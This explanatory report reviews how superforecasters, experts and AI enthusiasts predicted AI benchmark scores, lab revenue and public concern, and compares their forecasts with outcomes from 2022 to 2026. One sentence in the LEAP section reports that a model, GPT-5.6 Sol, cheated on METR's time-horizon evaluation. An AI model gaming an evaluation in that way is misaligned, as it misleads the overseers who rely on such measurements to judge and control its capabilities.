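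The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but not overall, and the climate results help explain why. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

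Specialists in AI and climate technology expected faster progress in their fields than generalists did. The specialists' forecasts were more accurate than the generalists' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. It is therefore hard to tell whether the AI specialists knew more about AI or were just optimistic about their own field, as the climate specialists were, and happened to be right.

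Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a forecaster from the 50th percentile to the 84th. It could improve accuracy only slightly on MATH and MMLU, because most of the superforecasters' errors were in the same direction.

Individual forecasters did not beat either "no change" or a continued trend line. The median forecasts did no better than the trend line and somewhat better than "no change", though the evidence for that is weak. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, both of which favour these baselines. Trend lines don't always beat people on AI benchmarks. In 2021, the recent trends on MATH and MMLU were almost flat, and a program that extended them would have missed the following year's results by even more than Hypermind's forecasters did.

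### Possible causes

The flat trends are one of the main explanations for the errors. The researchers who created MATH reported in January 2021 that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and that larger models alone would not be enough. Planned Obsolescence quotes their conclusion that substantial progress would require better algorithms. A forecaster who accepted this had little reason to expect 50% accuracy within 18 months.

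The better algorithms then arrived quickly. Minerva was trained on far more mathematical text than earlier models, wrote out its reasoning step by step, and gave the answer that most of its attempts agreed on. The 2021 forecasters had seen only simpler methods. It is hard to separate how much of their error came from unforeseen methods and how much from the slow trend, because the trend was slow largely for lack of those methods. Both explanations call for a wider probability distribution. One reader pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within about a year of the test's release. A forecaster who had collected such cases could reasonably have given MATH a few percent chance of a similar jump, although the reader admitted to having thought of this only afterwards.

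The 2023 round provides some evidence that the problem was missing information rather than a fixed reluctance to believe in AI. Once Minerva's results had shown what the new methods could do, Metaculus and Steinhardt forecast both benchmarks well. But some tournament entrants were slow to use public information. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, when the best score had just reached 50.3% or was about to. Steinhardt thinks they had missed the Minerva result, perhaps for lack of time. Those who forecast after 30 June could have found it with a quick search, so the fact that the method was unforeseen hardly excuses them. The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

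Developers might also raise benchmark scores faster than general ability by training models for the tests. MATH fits this explanation best, since both Minerva and the 2023 record-holder had extra training in mathematics. MMLU fits it badly. GPT-4 reached 86.4% after seeing only five example questions, without special training for the test, and Steinhardt credits the gain mainly to larger models. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, so models couldn't have memorised the answers, and OpenAI says its model used general methods, not ones designed for the contest. Companies clearly wanted models that were better at mathematics, but training for one test can't explain the whole pattern. Adversarial CIFAR-10 was the only one of the four original benchmarks to fall short of its forecast. Developers might have put less effort into it, or the problem might have been harder, but we can't tell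 which from the contest results.

A fourth explanation is that generalists expect too little change, a habit that serves them well in geopolitics. Members of one team in the 2022 tournament disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive, and the team attributed this to how much weight each member gave recent models. Some extrapolated from the impressive systems of the previous year or two, while others gave more weight to some 75 years of over-optimistic predictions about AI.

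The tournament's numbers partly support this. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on all four AI questions and on both climate technologies. But attachment to the status quo would have made their climate forecasts too low, and they instead expected about 32 times as much carbon capture as there was. Generalists also weren't the only people to underestimate AI. Steinhardt did so in 2021, despite working in the field, and so did Samotsvety. In a mid-2022 survey, many machine-learning researchers expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, but Planned Obsolescence counts that milestone as met within months. The survey's 2016 edition showed a more mixed pattern, with progress slower than expected in games and robotics and faster in language.

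The Metaculus crowd, which anyone can join, did best in the 2023 round. That suggests paying attention to AI matters more than being a specialist. People who answer AI questions on Metaculus choose to do so, whereas the tournament's superforecasters also had to answer questions on pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

### Money and efficiency

Both groups in the tournament also seem to have underestimated how fast companies would increase AI investment. The blog *Planned Obsolescence* reports that both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. In 2023, the blog predicted that the cost would probably pass $1 billion by 2025.

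*XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the two groups' forecasts with assumptions from Epoch AI. Compounding the paper's yearly growth rates over eight years gives a rough idea of the difference.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% | 34–91.4% |
| Spending after eight years, as a multiple of the start | 1.6–2.3 | 1.6–4.2 | 10–180 |
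| Yearly improvement in the efficiency of algorithms | 1.2–1.6 times | 1.4–1.7 times | 1.6–4.5 times |

Epoch's figures are estimates, and the 2030 question is still open. If the figures are roughly right, people expected much less money and less efficient use of it. Someone with those expectations would forecast lower benchmark scores even without any bias about what AI can do.

Readers of the tournament data noticed that the experts started with much higher forecasts of spending than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. Karger and colleagues found that discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts of the largest risks. On spending, however, it apparently moved the experts, who were better informed, away from what now looks like the truth.

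The institute could test whether low spending forecasts caused low benchmark forecasts. If they did, people who expected more spending should also have predicted higher scores on MATH and MMLU.

Steinhardt tested his reasoning more directly by writing down in July 2022 where he expected improvement on MATH to come from. He thought a gain of 14 points was easy to imagine, mostly from better ways of combining a model's attempts, more mathematical training and better prompts for step-by-step reasoning. Once the result was known, he attributed about 18 points of improvement as follows.

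| Source of the gain | Points |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-4 on its own correct step-by-step solutions | +8 |
| A larger model | +5 |
| A better balance between model size and training data | +4 |
| More general training data | +2 |
| Less mathematical training than Minerva | −1 |

He had anticipated most of these but had forgotten that a new model would also have more general data and could be worse than the old one in some respects. A median forecast can be accurate because errors happen to cancel out, and a written list of reasons lets readers see those errors. His breakdown is still a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published enough about how it trained GPT-4 for outsiders to check it.

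## How forecasters did from late 2024 to 2026

People who entered the contests of 2021 and 2022 had seen little of what language models could do. By the time AI Digest opened its survey of forecasts for 2025, on 30 November 2024, ChatGPT had been out for two years and companies were setting new benchmark records every few months.

The survey's 421 respondents were mostly followers of AI Digest. Half thought machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Epoch AI reports that three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The results show how well AI enthusiasts forecast a single year, and are little evidence of how well other people forecast.

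### Five benchmarks

Survey respondents predicted the best score that would be reached on each benchmark by the end of 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which changed some of the starting scores.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
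| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

All five medians were far more accurate than a forecast that scores would stay at their pre-o3 levels. The medians were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on OSWorld and Cybench, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the outcomes are open to argument, for the reasons given in the section on settling questions.

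Forecasters' worst miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI found two common mistakes in the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts. Some stressed how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend in the scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. But the winning score came from Anthropic, which ran 39 of the 40 tasks and reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 32 of them.

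The organisers' outdated starting score also contributed to the error. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which would have given a forecast of 72% if added to the correct starting score of 45%. The outdated figure could therefore account for about half of the 20-point miss.

On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that reasoning models suited the tasks, that companies were training hard for this test, and that scores tend to climb quickly once past the middle of the scale. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and is slightly puzzled that they led to a forecast that was too high. It doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because earlier analyses put the error rate at 5–10%. OpenAI's audit, published after the survey ended, makes that explanation more plausible. If about 16% of the problems are faulty, a model could not easily have reached the forecast 88%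 without having seen the answers.

A few respondents forecast average scores on RE-Bench above 1.82, which is the average of the estimated maximums for its seven tasks. They could have caught the error, because the survey's background notes listed those maximums.

### What o3 did to the forecasts

The survey's FrontierMath forecast looks like its best result because the errors of two groups offset each other. According to AI Futures Project, 138 people on the leaderboard answered before OpenAI announced o3 and 275 answered afterwards. The earlier group's median was about 30 points too low and the later group's about 10 points too high, which puts them near 11% and 51%, on either side of the combined median of 40%. If the survey had closed before the announcement, its forecast would have been a bad failure, since o3's reported score of 24% was already higher than the earlier group's forecast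 for the end of the following year.

About half of the later group's error may come from the change of testers, since Epoch AI's best score for o3 was more than five points below OpenAI's. The rest looks like overreaction to one striking result. Epoch AI's analyst made the same mistake in May 2025, when he expected the best score to clearly exceed 50% and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could do most graduate work seemed likely to solve around three-quarters of them. But the labels did not predict well which problems a model could solve, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

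The o3 announcement also raised forecasts on other benchmarks. Binksmith and colleagues describe the later RE-Bench forecasts as generally more bullish. Some respondents still reasoned from the old score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified, probably because the organisers updated their reference figures several weeks after the survey opened. Rankings in a survey like this should separate people who answered before the announcement from those who answered after it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, came 41st overall but eighth in the earlier group.

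### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

The other questions concerned effects outside the benchmarks, and the forecasts were less accurate.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk level rises to medium | Low | 60% | Yes |
| Its model autonomy risk level rises to medium | Low | 65% | Yes |
| Its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk level rises to high | Medium | 30% | Yes |
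| Its persuasion risk level rises to high | Medium | 40% | Annulled |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecast was on the right side of 50% for cybersecurity and autonomy, but the mean Brier score over the three settled risk questions is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Without the CBRN question, the mean is 0.14. With so few questions, the doubtful ruling on CBRN determines whether the forecasters look skilled.

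A model could also earn a high CBRN rating by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat. Many respondents argued that this was very hard, and Epoch AI agrees. But those respondents gave too little weight to the easier route of helping people with only basic training, which is how GPT-5.2 seems to have met the standard. Within months of the survey, when OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool for long web searches, it warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

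### Why revenue forecasts were so low

Revenue was the largest miss in the survey. Epoch AI doubts that this was because people confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, which would be lower for a growing company. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly used annualised revenue, two clearly used the yearly total, and the rest were too vague to tell. Anyone who simply multiplied the starting figure would also have reached the same forecast whichever measure they had in mind.

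The outdated starting figure matters more. Respondents saw a figure of $4.7 billion, and their median forecast was 3.4 times that. The same growth from the true figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion, which removes about 40% of the error. The rest of the error arose because respondents underestimated growth. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8.

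Extending past growth would have given a better forecast, even with the old figures. According to the survey's notes, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $1.3 billion in October 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024. At that growth rate, it would have reached about $18 billion by December 2025. Anthropic's had gone from $100 million in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, and the same rate for another year gives about $6 billion, for a combined total of nearly $25 billion. It is easier to pick a good trend after seeing the answer, though. The notes also included OpenAI's own projection of only $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, which was a reasonable basis for a low forecast.

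Forecasts of public concern about AI, by contrast, were too high. Gallup, a polling company, asks Americans each month what they consider the country's most important problem. In a poll of 1,000 people, about four would have named AI at the start of the forecast period and about six at the end, while the median forecast implied 20. Predicting no change would have been much closer. People who forecast more than 5% tended to expect job losses or worries about AI safety to push AI up the list. Epoch AI suspects that most others just picked a small round number.

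Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive at the pace people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the pace people with long timelines predict. The benchmark results fit the first part of this view. Revenue fits the second part less well, since even these enthusiasts expected only about half of what customers paid. High revenue doesn't prove that customers got their money's worth, but it is hard to reconcile with slow adoption.

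### One forecaster's errors

The AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey, and her review of her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, shows the same pattern. She answered on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She was too optimistic on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 soon exceeded her forecast. Her forecast for public concern was also somewhat too high, but her revenue forecast, about $17 billion, was too low. As she points out, this is the reverse of the usual complaint that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate usefulness.

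Cotra first blamed her $17 billion revenue forecast on misreading the question as asking for the year's total, which did turn out very close to that figure in 2025. She then realised that she had almost certainly produced her number by multiplying the survey's starting value, so the misreading had made no difference. Forecasters' later explanations of their errors can therefore be wrong even when they fit the numbers closely. The revenue error was common. Her forecast was slightly above the median, and she still finished third.

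### Short and long timelines

The survey found no evidence that people who expect general AI soon forecast benchmarks better, as they should if they understand the technology better. On the five benchmarks, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and those who expected it later had +0.059, where higher is better. The difference is tiny compared with the leaderboard's range of about −6 to 2, and with a p-value of 0.39 it could easily be chance.

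Of the two groups, the one with short timelines tended to forecast higher scores, including on FrontierMath. High forecasts did well on Cybench and badly on SWE-bench Verified, so each group's gains on some questions offset its losses on others. Three members of the AI Futures Project, who mostly have short timelines, placed 10th, 16th and 41st. Compared with other entrants, they did particularly well on Cybench and public concern, and worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where their forecasts were too high.

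People can also agree about benchmarks and disagree about what follows from them. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is over how strongly a high benchmark score indicates the ability to do a job, and another year of scores won't settle that, even if forecasters predict them well.

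Respondents who expected such machines later forecast the benchmarks as well as those who expected them sooner. This undercuts the reading, which AI Futures Project calls naive, that the respondents' roughly accurate benchmark forecasts put the world on course for their median date of 2030. The comparison covered a narrow range of views, however. Nine in ten respondents expected such machines by 2040, so most of the "long" group would count as having short timelines almost anywhere else.

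### Were the ranges too narrow?

Respondents could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the seven numerical questions, 702 of 906 valid ranges (77%) contained it.

| Question | Valid ranges | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
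| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

The share is 81% for the benchmarks taken together and 65% for revenue and public concern. The benchmark result is good, but fewer than two in five of those who answered a question gave a valid range, and those who did may have been the more careful forecasters. There were also only seven outcomes, so a different result on one or two of them would have changed the total noticeably.

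The computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini found much worse overconfidence among his own readers. In late 2024 he asked them 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, on topics such as laundry robots, the valuations of AI companies and the risk of a catastrophe. For each quantity, they gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) showed that many of these forecasts had to be wrong, before any of the outcomes was known.

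Carlini's method works because ranges that don't overlap can't all be right. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe forecast what percentage of human entrants an AI system will beat in a programming contest. Ana says 40–70%, Ben says 60–80% and Chloe says 85–99%. An outcome of 65% would make Ana and Ben right, but no outcome could make all three right. Carlini's readers could have made sure of being right by answering 0–100%, but on his question about programming contests, no possible answer fell inside more than half of their ranges. If they had been well calibrated, about 90% of their ranges should have contained the answer on average.

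Carlini reports similar overconfidence on all the questions, among both people who expect AGI soon and people who think language models are a fad. Some of the disagreement could have come from the wording. His question referred to "a widely recognized competitive programming contest", so two readers thinking of different contests might both have given sensible ranges that didn't overlap. The wording could hardly explain a gap between 90% and 50% by itself.

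The two sets of ranges probably differ in large part because of their horizons. AI Digest's respondents forecast about a year ahead and could see the current score. Carlini's readers forecast two to six years ahead, where ranges need to be much wider and people have less practice setting them.

### The LEAP panel's early results

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, has asked mostly about future dates, but two of its questions about the end of 2026 already have partial answers.

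Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later models could score lower, but the question will still settle at 33% or more.

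The test had only 15 problems, so this is less dramatic than it sounds. The experts' 14% amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, and had solved three different problems between them.

Luck matters a lot on such a small test. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time. If developers entered ten such models with independent results, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would solve five or more. The forecast was for the best score by any model, so a good forecast had to allow for one model getting lucky as well as for real improvement. The experts' forecast was too low either way, but they misjudged what AI could do by less than the 33% score suggests.

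The other question was about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the longest horizon by the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

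That is already above the public's median and close to the other two medians, and METR published it with more than seven months of the year left. It is harder to tell whether a later model has passed 3.5 hours, because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and METR could not produce a robust estimate for it in June.

The panel's near-term forecasts implied faster progress than its long-term ones. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December means doubling about every seven months, close to the average pace since 2019. At that rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert's date was 2030, the median superforecaster's was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, or may have considered the two questions separately. The superforecasters expected slightly faster progress here than the experts did, the opposite of the 2022 tournament.

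### Forecasts for 2026 that are still open

AI Digest's second survey asked about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift. Its questions are about the end of 2026, so none of the year-end figures is final. Play-money markets that copy two of the questions give some idea of what people expected, but they show traders' odds rather than the survey respondents' medians.

- **METR's doubling time.** Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave a 53% chance in March that the time horizon would double in less than four months, and only 5% to more than seven months. Unresolved.
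- **Public opinion.** Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* gave an 86% chance in April that more Americans would tell the pollster YouGov that AI's drawbacks outweigh its benefits than the reverse. Unresolved.

Cotra published her own forecasts in January. She gave each a range, with a 20% chance that the outcome would fall below it and a 20% chance that it would fall above it.

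| Measure at the end of 2026 | Latest value in January | Cotra's median | Her range |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon at 50% success | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Combined annualised revenue of the three companies | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60–300 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the most important problem | 1% | 2% | 1–7% |

She had clearly learned from her revenue error. Her median is 3.6 times the starting value, and her range allows for almost tenfold growth. By early March she already thought her time-horizon forecast was much too cautious. All three questions remain unresolved.

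Cotra also listed ten tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) checked them with the help of two AI models.

| Subject | About 80% likely | Status in August | About 20% likely | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
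| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of festival quality | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the Olympiad's hardest problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

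Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of completed tasks doesn't show this on its own. If each task's chance of being completed stayed constant through the year until it was done, her probabilities implied that between three and four of the ten would be done by mid-August. Two clearly were, or four counting the probable and ambiguous cases. Her estimate must rest more on how easily AI completed those tasks, especially in mathematics, than on how many it completed. She also warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

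### Enthusiasts and expert panels

Readers of AI Digest came close on most benchmarks, while LEAP's experts were too low on their clearest early test. This may suggest that enthusiasts forecast AI better than experts do, and Todd (2026) offers some support for a ranking of that kind. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts less so, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. Todd also graded an article of his own and judged it too cautious.

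But the enthusiasts and the experts were answering different questions. Both groups were forecasting about a year ahead, so the horizon doesn't explain the difference in their results. (The 2022 tournament asked about dates at least two years away, which helps explain its larger errors.) The choice of benchmark explains more. Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems were near the bottom of the scale, where one new model can multiply the best score. AI Digest's respondents faced a similar case in FrontierMath, and those who answered before o3 did no better than LEAP's experts. They forecast about 11% for a year ahead, and the best score reached 24% within weeks. The experts forecast 14%, and the best score soon reached 33%. Two-thirds of the enthusiasts had the advantage of answering after the FrontierMath jump.

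Forecasters' errors also depended on the year. Cotra and the AI Futures Project's forecasters overestimated progress on several benchmarks in 2025, then found in early 2026 that they had underestimated progress. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that AI coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than the group expected. LEAP's forecasts were about 2026, so its experts may seem cautious partly because progress that year surprised the enthusiasts too.

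Forecasters on Metaculus answered the AI Digest questions in February 2025 with identical wording, so the two groups can be roughly compared. Their forecast for Cybench was 62.3%, almost the same as the survey's. They were closer to the outcome than the survey on SWE-bench Verified, at 77.3%, and on revenue, at $19.7 billion, but further off on OSWorld, at 52.3%. Only three or four people had answered each question, too few to rank the two groups, but the results suggest that the errors on Cybench and revenue weren't peculiar to AI Digest's readers.

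A fair comparison would put the same questions to both groups in the same week. AI Digest and LEAP came close in 2026 with their questions about METR's time horizon, but AI Digest asked in January how fast it would double, and LEAP asked in spring how long it would be at an 80% success rate. The same METR measurements will inform both answers, but comparing the two sets of forecasts will require an assumption about how one quantity converts into the other.
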